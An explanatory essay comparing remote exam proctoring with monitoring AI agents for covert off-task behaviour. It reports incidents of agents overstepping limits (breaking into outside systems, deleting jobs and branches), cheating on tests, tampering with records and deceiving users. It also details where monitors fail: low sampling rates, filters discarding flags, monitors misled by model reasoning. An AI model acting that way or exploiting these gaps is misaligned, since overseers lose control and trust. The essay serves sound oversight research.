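# Lessons from remote exam proctoring for monitoring AI agents for covert off-task behavior

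## How exam proctoring and AI agent monitoring work

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam over the internet. The test taker sits at home while a human proctor, software, or both look for signs of cheating through the camera, the microphone and the activity on the screen. Commercial products have existed since the 2000s, and campus closures in 2020 made them widespread. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020), in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, cite a poll from that year in which 54% of educational institutions used them.

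Monitoring AI agents is similar to proctoring exams. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies let agents edit software and run experiments with little supervision, and some worry that an agent might work on something else and disguise it as its assigned task. Like careful exam cheating, this covert off-task behavior is hard to spot because most of what an observer sees is ordinary work. Universities have had longer to learn what remote monitoring achieves, so their experience may be useful to people who monitor agents.

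### Three forms of proctoring

*State-of-the-Art of Commercial Proctoring Systems* (Arnò, Galassi and colleagues, 2021) sorts the products into live, recorded and automated proctoring. In live proctoring, a person watches in real time and can interrupt the exam. In recorded proctoring, a teacher or hired reviewer watches the video only after the exam. In automated proctoring, software analyzes the video, sound and computer activity and flags whatever looks suspicious, and a person normally checks the flags. The categories overlap, and many vendors sell a mixture.

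Live proctors don't necessarily watch each test taker continuously. ProctorExam, one of the products that Arnò and colleagues describe, shows the proctor a panel of test takers and rotates between them every seven seconds. Software is attractive mainly because watching everyone properly takes a lot of labor. But Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams*, think it almost impossible to rely on software alone to decide who cheated, because its workings are opaque and its training data may be biased. Drinking water can involve enough movement for the software to flag a student's behavior as abnormal.

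Most vendors seem to leave decisions that affect the exam to people, at least according to their public product descriptions. Heinrich (2025), in *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, reviewed the descriptions of 33 products and found 24 detailed enough to classify. Of those, 21 set automated flags, but only three let software make decisions that affect the exam, such as ending it. Heinrich could not try the products, so these counts reflect what vendors advertise. Even when a product is designed to include human review, that review may not happen. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* that one proctoring company found people reviewed only about 10% of the videos its software had flagged. The company then stopped selling proctoring by software alone.

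### An automated exam session, step by step

Before the first question, the test taker holds an identity card up to the camera, and a proctor or a face-matching program compares it with the live picture. Some products also check the person's typing rhythm. The test taker then does a room scan, turning the camera through 360 degrees to show that no helper or forbidden material is there. The software may repeat the face check during the exam, in case someone else has taken the seat.

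Next, the software restricts what the test taker can do on the computer. Proctorio, a widely used product, disables new browser tabs, printing, the clipboard and right-clicking, and blocks access to other programs. This locked browser prevents actions that the camera could only record.

During the exam, the software uses the camera to count faces, flagging when there are none or more than one, and to estimate where the student's head and eyes point. It uses the microphone to detect voices and other noise, and it logs keystrokes, copying and pasting, and changes to the browser window. Few of these events are cheating in themselves. Heinrich contrasts these data, which mostly describe the student's body and behavior, with plagiarism checks, which examine the submitted work.

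The software then turns the signals into a score. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio does this. The teacher picks a profile, which gives a weight to each kind of event. The default profile gives equal weight to leaving the exam page, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, noise, head and eye movement, a second face and leaving the room, and no weight to keystrokes. Proctorio then calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100, which by default is low up to 35, medium from 36 to 59 and high from 60. It also counts "abnormalities", where the student's behavior departs from the group average. The teacher can change the profile even after the exam, and this can change the score considerably. One recording scored 36 under the default profile and 62 under one that weighted sound more heavily.

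The reviewer comes last, and the score affects how much of the recording they see. In the trial by Bergmans and colleagues, staff watched a recording in full if it scored above 30, watched only the peaks if it scored between 21 and 30, and spot-checked it if it scored 20 or below. So when the software misses something, the reviewer is likely to miss it too. In that trial, the software flagged none of the six students the researchers had asked to cheat.

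### An AI agent's session

An agent's session begins with an instruction, and the agent responds with tool calls, which are commands that a computer executes before returning the results to the model. In one case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the company's programming agent, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

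The transcript is a log of the instruction, the agent's actions, the tool results and, where available, the agent's written reasoning. The system that runs the agent produces this log, so it can be far more complete than a webcam's view of a room, though logs have gaps too.

Software called a monitor, usually another AI model, then reads the transcript and flags or blocks suspicious actions. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, instructs its monitors to look for actions outside the scope of the task, transfers of money or information that nobody requested, weakened protections, or "some goal of its own alongside the user's task". Reading and exploring count as normal. Finally, the monitor gives a number, which serves the same purpose as Proctorio's suspicion level.

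People review flagged transcripts, judge whether the activity is concerning, and decide what to do about it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes, though, that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before it reaches a reviewer. Companies want such filters because of the volume of transcripts. When Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for agents that had reached the internet during tests, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, too many for people to read, so the company had its own model, Claude, do the second pass.

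A person can watch an AI agent as it works, much as a live proctor watches a test taker, but the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did. They gave agents small, quick tasks, glanced at the work in progress at most, and checked the result at the end.

An exam flag mostly points to a sign of possible cheating, such as a glance or a voice, whereas the transcript in the branch case shows the action itself. It may still be unclear whether the user permitted that action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor correctly recognized a dangerous action but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent.

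### Blocking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

Some monitors can block an agent's command before it runs. In Anthropic's auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". Its first stage is fast and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons through only the actions that the first stage flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which keeps the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, stop the session and bring in a person.

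Offline monitoring, the subject of GovAI's analysis, examines actions after they have run. The monitor has time to review the whole session and can detect patterns that no single step reveals, but it cannot prevent the first harm. This limitation matters more for agents than for exams, because a university that discovers cheating a week later can still withhold the grade, while a company may not be able to recover a deleted database or retrieve data that an agent has sent out.

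Neither live nor offline monitoring is reliably better at detecting misbehavior. In September 2026 Anthropic replayed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. New live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents. New offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, also caught two. They missed the most serious one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Three incidents are too few to rank the two approaches, but they show the risk of letting a monitor read the reasoning of the model it is checking.

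### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

The same arithmetic applies to a proctoring product and an agent monitor. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, 20 contain a real violation.

| | Real violation | Innocent session |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 | 49 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 931 |

- The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
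- The miss rate is the rest: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sessions that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain a real violation: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real violation: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with precision. Here the monitor flags only one innocent session in twenty, but three out of four flags are wrong because innocent sessions are so much more common. If the 1,000 sessions included 2 violations instead of 20, the same monitor's precision would fall to about 3%.

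Anthropic publishes the miss rate and false-alarm rate for auto mode, calling them the false-negative and false-positive rates. The full system missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about nine missed actions. These two rates aren't enough to calculate precision, because Anthropic collected the samples separately and they don't show how common dangerous actions are.

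These rates are per action, while exam studies usually count whole sessions. If errors were independent, an agent that made 200 such calls would have a more than 50% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. That is tolerable only because the agent usually needs just one retry after a wrongful block.

### Why an agent might take a dangerous action

A monitor's designers also need to know what sort of misconduct they expect. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action:

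1. **Overeager help.** The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find.
2. **An honest mistake.** The agent takes a shared resource for one that belongs only to the test.
3. **Planted instructions.** Text hidden in a file or web page redirects the agent toward an attacker's aim. The usual term is prompt injection.
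4. **A goal of its own.** The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its user and developer did not intend.

The fourth reason looks most like the case of a student who hides cheating, since such an agent would have a reason to appear innocent. Planted instructions resemble it in part, because the agent leaves its task, but the intent to deceive is an outsider's. An agent that is mistaken or merely overeager has nothing to hide. When Anthropic published the list in March 2026, it said it did not currently see the fourth reason in practice.

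Later evidence complicates that statement but doesn't clearly overturn it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded, in the words of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists actual incidents, including 25 that combined overreach with deception. In five of those, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

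More serious cases followed in the summer. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents under test, directed at real people and organizations. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports a separate case in which agents stuck on an impossible test looked for ways to cheat and some tampered with the records. By contrast, Anthropic found only recklessness and biased reasoning in its own four break-ins, with no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to evade oversight.

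So there is still little evidence of agents with a separate, hidden goal. Students who cheat rarely have a separate goal either; they break the rules to pass the exam. Their closest counterpart is an agent that breaks the rules to complete its assigned task and hides that it did so, which combines the first and fourth reasons. Such agents have appeared outside staged laboratory scenarios.

### An analogy without a direct test

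No study appears to have directly tested the analogy between test takers and agents, for example by checking whether the methods that work best on proctored students also work best on monitored agents.

The closest experiment to an exam with an announced reviewer is *Truthgate* (2026), which gave coding agents tasks that they could not pass honestly. On 60 such tasks, a notice that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript cut one model's cheating from 22 tasks to 8. In another part of the work, an AI judge with the full record caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Its precision was 92%, partly because 21% of the runs were cheats, a higher rate than most exam providers or companies would expect. The five false alarms also had some basis. In three of them, the agent had adapted its code to fit a faulty test. The experiment had no human test takers, so it cannot show whether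 agents respond to being watched for the same reasons that students do.

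## Measuring how much cheating is caught

The detection rate in the example above was easy to calculate because the table included the four violations that the monitor missed. In practice, a university knows how many students it caught, and a company knows how many transcripts its monitor flagged, but neither knows how many violations it missed. The most direct way to find out is for testers to plant violations, without telling the reviewers which sessions are staged, and count how many are caught.

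### Why a count of caught cheats is not enough

To calculate its detection rate, a university needs to know how many students cheated as well as how many it caught. Catching 30 in a year is a detection rate of 75% if 40 students cheated, but 10% if 300 did.

A rising count is also hard to interpret. Inside Higher Ed reported figures from ProctorU, a remote proctoring company, showing that recorded misconduct rose 14-fold between 2019 and 2021. Students may have cheated far more once exams moved into their homes, but ProctorU may also have become better at noticing misconduct or started recording behavior it used to let pass.

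Instructors who use proctoring can't know how much cheating it catches, because they never hear about the cases it misses. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) surveyed 26 educators who had used it. Eleven agreed that it reduced cheating and eleven disagreed. One of those who disagreed guessed that it catches cheating less than 25% of the time.

Companies that monitor AI agents have the same problem. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that we learn little from this if employees catch only the obvious cases, because the monitor and the employees could both be missing the rest.

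Anthropic searched for agents that had reached the internet during tests and identified three break-ins. In August 2026, it found a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed, which contained a fourth. A much wider scan then found the same four again. That is somewhat reassuring, but finding four out of four known cases is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. It also does not measure how well the scan detects incidents that look different from the four Anthropic already knew about.

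### How to run a planted test

The procedure is much the same for exams and for agents:

1. Choose the kinds of violation to plant, and decide in advance what counts as catching one. A mark by the software, a remark by a proctor and a cancelled result are three different things.
2. Mix the staged sessions with honest ones. Otherwise a reviewer who suspects everybody would get a perfect score. It helps to include some honest people who look suspicious.
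3. Keep the reviewers unaware of which sessions are staged. Ideally they don't know that a test is under way at all, since people probably look harder when they expect to find something.
4. Count the planted violations that the reviewers caught and the honest sessions that they wrongly suspected.
5. Report an interval around each rate, meaning the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result.

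The second and third steps are difficult in a real exam because few universities would let students cheat for a grade. A mock exam avoids this problem. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes one that education students took a week before their real final. The researchers told some of them to cheat, then checked how well various statistical indicators separated these students from the rest. They couldn't have measured this with ordinary exam records, because nobody knows for certain who cheated. They could have used a computer simulation, but simulated answers fit the statistical model more neatly than real ones do.

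### The Twente experiment

The best-known planted test of automated proctoring is the trial by Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente. The university had decided early in the pandemic not to rely on online proctoring, and its computer science students overwhelmingly opposed it. Before the university settled its policy, the researchers wanted to know how well Proctorio worked.

Thirty of the 720 students in the computer science bachelor's program volunteered. The university paid them for their time. They sat a test that resembled one from a first-year course they had already taken, and the result didn't count toward anything. The researchers divided them into three groups:

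- Six students cheated. Some had offered to, and the researchers picked the others at random. They chose their own methods and could discuss them with one another, but the researchers asked them to concentrate on technical methods.
- Five students took the test honestly but acted nervous, by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The researchers hoped to find out whether this would trigger false alarms.
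- Nineteen students took the test honestly and behaved as they would in a real exam.

All of them worked under the strictest browser setting, which allowed no other tabs or programs. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording. The reviewers didn't know who had been given which role, but they could see what Proctorio had marked.

| | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
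|---|---|---|---|
| **Proctorio: cheats flagged** | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 46% |
| **Reviewers: cheats caught** | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| **Proctorio: honest students flagged** | 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 14% |
| **Reviewers: honest students suspected** | 1 of 24 | 4% | 0.1% to 21% |

Bergmans and colleagues report the counts, and the intervals are calculated from them using the standard exact method. Proctorio flagged none of the nervous students, but this isn't much of an achievement, because any system that flags nobody has a false-alarm rate of zero.

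The 95% interval for 0 of 6 is wide, running from 0% to about 46%. If the true detection rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of missing all six is (1 − *p*)⁶. At a detection rate of 46%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. So Proctorio might catch almost half of such cheats and have missed these six by chance. In general, after *n* planted cheats and no catches, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is about 17% for 20 planted cheats and under 4% for 100.

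Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity "very close to zero", but six cases are too few to establish that. Their practical conclusion still holds, because even at the most favorable end of the interval, Proctorio would have missed more than half of these cheats.

#### Could better settings have helped?

Few universities would review only the sessions that Proctorio rates as highly suspicious. Eindhoven University of Technology, for instance, recommends that staff always review the sessions with the top 20% of suspicion scores. The researchers therefore also checked which cheating students would have been in that group.

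Under the default profile, one cheat reached the top 20%, with a score of 48. This appears to be the student a reviewer caught. Two more reached the top 20% under stricter profiles, which the researchers had designed to catch the students they already knew were cheating. The reviewers had cleared both. The researchers then tried to build a separate profile for each remaining cheat. For three of the six, no combination of settings could bring the student into the top 20%.

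This result is more informative than 0 of 6. A miss may be due to a badly chosen threshold, which a university can fix. But if no weighting of the signals distinguishes a cheat from honest students, the software hasn't recorded anything useful about the cheating, and changing the threshold won't help. The other three cases show only what is possible with hindsight, since teachers don't know in advance whom the profile should catch.

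The reviewers' result is harder to interpret because Proctorio's scores determined how much of each recording they watched. By those scores, they should have watched three of the six cheaters' recordings in full, two only at the peaks, and one as a spot check. So they probably missed two cheaters despite watching their full recordings.

#### How far the result generalizes

Several features of the trial probably made the cheats harder to catch than average. The participants were computer science students, who know more about computers than most test takers. They could compare notes, and they had less reason to be nervous than someone risking a degree. Volunteers may also have had strong opinions about proctoring and wanted to beat it. Proctoring software has also changed since 2021, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

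However, the researchers asked for technical methods partly because an earlier informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect simpler ones, such as cheat sheets. They still think it would easily catch the crudest cheating, such as two students sitting together and openly collaborating, but none of the six tried that.

The six cases weren't really independent either. The students talked to each other and mostly settled on similar approaches, so the trial is closer to a test of two or three methods than of six. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

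Despite all this, later authors still rely on the trial. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, a study of medical exams, cites it for the claim that Proctorio has good specificity (a low false-alarm rate) but very low sensitivity. There doesn't seem to be a larger published replication, or a controlled test with staged cheating that clearly favors proctoring. Researchers who defend proctoring more often compare the scores of proctored and unproctored students, which may show that proctoring prevents cheating but can't show how much it detects.

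### Caveon's undercover tests

Caveon, an exam security company, tests human proctors by having its employees or contractors, whom it calls secret shoppers, book a place in a real exam. They behave like ordinary candidates but break the rules in simple ways. The organization that runs the exam requests the test, but the secret shoppers try to go unnoticed by the proctors. Caveon's March 2026 press release, *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts*, summarizes more than 100 such sessions in professional certification and licensing exams.

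Overall, the proctors missed more than 90% of the staged cheating and theft of exam questions. When they noticed something, they usually gave a verbal warning and let the exam continue.

In remote exams:

- 91% of the undercover test takers kept printed notes within reach and used them unnoticed.
- Just over half used a phone, and 96% of those photographed the exam undetected.
- 60% completed the exam with another person in the room.
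- 31% left the camera's view for an unauthorized break and returned without challenge.

In test centers:

- 97% got notes or other prohibited material through check-in, and all of those who brought them in used them without anyone stopping them.
- 52% got at least one phone into the exam room.
- Of the people with a phone, 85% photographed exam questions. Proctors caught only 18%, always after the photos had been taken.

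Taken at face value, these figures are worse for proctoring than the Twente results, because Caveon's testers used methods that any candidate could try, while the Twente students were skilled and used technical ones. The test-center figures also suggest that the problem isn't specific to webcams, since proctors in the same room missed most of the violations too.

There are good reasons not to take Caveon's figures at face value, though. The press release promotes Observer, a monitoring product that Caveon sells as an alternative to conventional proctoring. It gives percentages without the counts behind them, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. If 25 remote testers used a phone and the proctors caught one, the 96% miss rate would be correct, but the true detection rate could be anything up to about 20%. The clients asked for these tests, so they may not be typical of other organizations.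 Caveon also gives no false-alarm rate.

Some of the percentages aren't detection rates. For example, 31% of people left the camera's view and returned unchallenged, but it isn't clear how many tried to leave. If only a third tried, the proctors missed nearly all of them, but if everyone tried, the proctors challenged most of them.

The data are also older than the press release suggests. Kim, Caveon's marketing director, says in *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release* that the company presented the same aggregate results at a conference in 2024. Kim also concedes that Observer has the same gaps as traditional proctoring in detecting fraud that leaves no visible sign, and recommends combining it with exams that are harder to cheat on.

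A more detailed account by a colleague shows why testers should define beforehand what counts as a catch. Foster's *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam* lists nine violations during remote testing, of which the proctor noticed two and gave only warnings. In a test center, the proctor noticed one of seven violations, a prohibited break, and allowed it. It is debatable whether that counts as a catch, because the proctor saw the tester leave the room but apparently didn't realize the tester was going to read hidden notes.

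### Planting violations for AI agents

Sample size should be much less of a problem with AI agents. Testers can write transcripts, or have a model write them, and plant them among real ones without recruiting students or booking an exam. A test with a hundred planted transcripts would be modest for an AI company, though a test of that size would be enormous for a university. Testers can also run the same transcript through two versions of a monitor to compare them fairly.

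Large tests are possible with human reviewers too. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

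With so many cases, the intervals are narrow, at about 12% to 16% for people and 87% to 91% for auto mode. Like Caveon, Anthropic was testing a rival to its own product, but it published the counts and Caveon did not. The testers also had no project of their own to protect.

### Following a planted transcript to the end

The permission test had one step, in which the person or the classifier either stopped the command or didn't. Offline monitoring has several steps. The monitor flags a transcript, further filters determine whether a person sees it, and that person decides whether to escalate it for investigation. A plant can be missed at any of these steps.

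GovAI argues that the figures companies publish don't allow outsiders to judge the whole process, and makes five recommendations. Companies should:

1. Report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of the planted transcripts the system sends to a human reviewer.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewer escalates.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
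5. Make sure that the planted attacks resemble real ones, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

An invented example with 100 planted transcripts shows how much the later steps can matter.

| Step | Transcripts left | Share of the previous step | Share of all plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | 100 | | |
| **Flagged by the monitor** | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| **Sent to a person** | 60 | 67% | 60% |
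| **Escalated by that person** | 45 | 75% | 45% |

A company that published only the monitor's result would report a detection rate of 90%, but the whole process caught only 45 of the 100 attacks (45%, with an interval of about 35% to 55%). The overall rate is so much lower because the losses at each step multiply, even though no single step looks terrible.

Even the 45% rate applies only if the monitor sees the session. If the company monitors only half of its sessions, and attacks are equally likely in the other half, the rate falls to about 23%. Companies often sample individual actions instead of whole sessions. Anthropic's monitor reads 25% of the consequential actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the sampling is random and a session has ten such actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one at the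 25% rate and a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of that name, points out that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The filters between the monitor and the human reviewer deserve particular attention because they discard so many flagged transcripts. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The researchers want companies to measure detection from end to end, including human review.

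There is very little evidence of this kind so far. Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of real traffic. The second stage of the system, which discards 95% of what the monitor flags, surfaced four of the five. This is encouraging, but with only five transcripts, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to more than 99%. Anthropic also acknowledged that it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on detection.

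In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage of filtering didn't surface them, probably because it focused on more dangerous kinds of misconduct. Testers who counted only the monitor's flags would have recorded both incidents as caught.

Outside evaluators haven't filled the gap yet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a pilot in which METR examined agent monitoring from inside a company. The pilot addressed most of the questions about the monitor's coverage and accuracy. Future assessments still need to check whether flags reach the right people, and quickly enough to prevent harm. Such results may also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

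### The Apollo Research retest

A company that repeatedly tests its monitor on the same planted cases may end up teaching to the test, fixing the monitor's failures on those cases without making it any better at catching new ones.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, dealt with this by keeping some of its planted attacks secret. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. It then shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, and tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

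The improvement on the secret set is the best evidence that the classifier improved in general. The 7% miss rate is a little less convincing, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, so this result has no interval either. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. On the small sample of real dangerous actions mentioned earlier, the miss rate was 17%.

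### Plants that are too easy

How hard a planted violation is to catch depends on how well it blends in with ordinary work. A blatant attack can be easier to recognize than a mild one, so a monitor that catches malicious plants may still miss milder ones. The testers' choice of plants can change the measured catch rate more than the quality of the monitor does.

Anthropic's tests of one monitor show how much a detection rate can depend on the test cases. The monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behavior, and 87% of a set from a difficult benchmark. It caught approximately 0% against the best strategy that a METR staff member devised while looking for weaknesses. A company could honestly publish any of these figures as its detection rate.

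An average over several kinds of planted violation can also mislead. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious violations and 10% of subtle ones. If 90 of 100 planted violations are obvious, the test gives a detection rate of about 87%. But if 80 of 100 real violations are subtle, the true rate is 27%. Reporting a rate for each kind avoids this, because readers can weight the rates by their own guess at the mix of real violations.

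A bad result on easy plants is more informative than a good one, because reviewers who miss obvious violations will presumably miss subtle ones too. Caveon's figures would therefore be very damaging if an independent tester confirmed them, and it is worrying that people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. With hard plants, a good result is the more informative one. The Twente trial doesn't show how well Proctorio would do against clumsy cheaters, but there would have been some reason to trust a system that caught all six cheaters.

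One way to get realistic planted cases is to reuse real incidents. Anthropic did this with seven transcripts of reckless or insecure behavior by its own agents, and its monitor flagged five. The sample is small, and a company can only reuse incidents it has noticed, which may be the ones that are easy to catch. Another way is to provoke misconduct instead of scripting it. The *Truthgate* tasks, which no agent could pass honestly, produced 55 cases of cheating. Exam researchers can hardly do the same, since they'd have to drive unsuspecting students to cheat. But this method only produces the kind of misconduct that the task prompts, and an agent with a hidden goal of its own might give up on an impossible task.

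A company may also care more about catching at least one violation than about catching every one, because a single confirmed case would start an investigation. Anthropic argues that a misaligned agent would probably act more than once. With the 45% detection rate from the invented example, three independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one catch. But the attempts may well not be independent. An agent that has found something the monitor can't detect could repeat it undetected, just as the cheats at Twente chose similar methods and Proctorio missed them all.

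## Deciding what to record and what to block

No choice of settings would have caught three of the six cheaters at Twente, because nothing Proctorio recorded distinguished them from honest students. An exam provider in that position can record more, such as the view from a second camera, or make the violation impossible, for instance by holding the exam on its own computers. Recording intrudes on honest test takers and produces material that someone has to review. Blocking is more dependable where it works, but it also hinders people who have a good reason to do what it prevents. Companies face the same choice between recording and blocking with every tool they give an AI agent.

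### What an exam proctor can't see

Most vendors of exam software expect the same few kinds of cheating. According to *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg et al.), they expect students to search the internet, open documents or programs on their computer, or consult a device, a person or printed material. Their software locks the browser, records sound and checks faces to counter these methods.

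The table sorts cheating by what hides it from the proctor. Some measures in the last column are practical only in a test center.

| What the proctor can't see | Signal that could show it | Measure that would close it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Material outside the camera's view** | Repeated glances away from the screen | A room scan, a second camera, or a bare desk in a test center |
| **A second device** | Glances away, or sounds from the device | Collecting phones at the door |
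| **Software hidden from the locked browser** | An unapproved program running on the computer | A computer that belongs to the exam provider |
| **A helper** | A second voice or face | A proctor in the room |
| **An impostor** | A face or typing rhythm that doesn't match the registered person | An identity check by a person, repeated during the exam |
| **Wearable devices** | A visible watch or earpiece, but possibly nothing in the case of glasses | Inspection at the door and a ban on watches |

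Most of these signals are weak. A student who keeps looking away may be reading notes, checking a phone or thinking, and the camera can't show which. A second voice is better evidence, though it could belong to a housemate. The camera is almost useless against hidden software, since a student who reads from their own screen looks like any other student.

Blocking is also hard on a computer that the student owns. Burgess and colleagues analyzed the four exam programs used by more than 90% of leading US law schools and all remote state bar exams, and found the protections in all four easy to bypass. The vendors may have fixed those weaknesses since, but the student still controls the computer the program runs on.

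Vendors try to compensate by giving their software deep access to the computer. Most of the four programs install a service that can see everything the user does. Burgess and colleagues also found that private information was sent to a vendor's servers during the exam, including logs from before the exam started. Honest students lose privacy whether or not the software stops a capable cheater.

### How exam bodies responded in 2025 and 2026

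#### Wearables in the exam room

Students can use wearable devices to cheat undetected in front of an invigilator as well as a webcam. In England, cheating with devices was already the most common kind of student malpractice when Ian Bauckham, head of the exams regulator Ofqual, warned about smart glasses in June 2026. Bauckham thinks traditional invigilation was never designed to handle such technology (The News International, *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, 2026). He expected the ban on phones in schools to help somewhat by making the exam rules easier to enforce (Kenney, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, 2026).

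In November, Bauckham told exam boards to have staff trained by the summer 2027 exams to recognize and respond to misuse of wearables. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) added that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone" and gave the boards until the end of the month to explain what else they would do. It is unclear how much the training will help, since Caveon's undercover testers had little trouble using phones in test centers, and phones are easier to recognize than smart glasses.

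A blanket ban is simpler to enforce than a rule that depends on recognizing the device. Le Defi Media Group's *Cambridge : tolérance zéro face à la tricherie* reports that the body that runs Cambridge exams in Mauritius has banned watches from exam rooms since June 2026, so invigilators there don't need to tell a smart watch from an ordinary one. A blanket ban won't work for glasses, because many students need them to read the paper. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) doubts that banning the technology will solve the problem.

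Ofqual's letter also covers unsupervised student work, where neither recording nor blocking is realistic. Extended writing is the main worry, since teachers increasingly can't establish whether it is the student's own. Ofqual plans to propose changes to the extended writing done for A-level history and three English A levels. So besides recording and blocking, an exam body can redesign the assessment.

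#### Calls to end unsupervised remote exams

Many university exams taken at home have no proctor of any kind. Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, wrote a report on them for the think tank Policy Exchange in August 2026, using freedom of information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), 78% of the universities relied on remote online exams that counted toward a grade, but only 10% used online proctoring for all of them. About a third of the policies for these exams didn't mention generative AI, and 70% of universities planned to keep using unsupervised online exams.

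Newton wants universities to stop using remote exams immediately and return to assessment in person. These figures show how vulnerable a system can be when nobody records or blocks anything. They aren't evidence that proctoring fails, because most of the universities weren't proctoring all their remote exams. Vince Cable, a former party leader who endorsed the report, would still allow remote exams that are "fully secure", but the Twente and Caveon results make it hard to know which exams would qualify.

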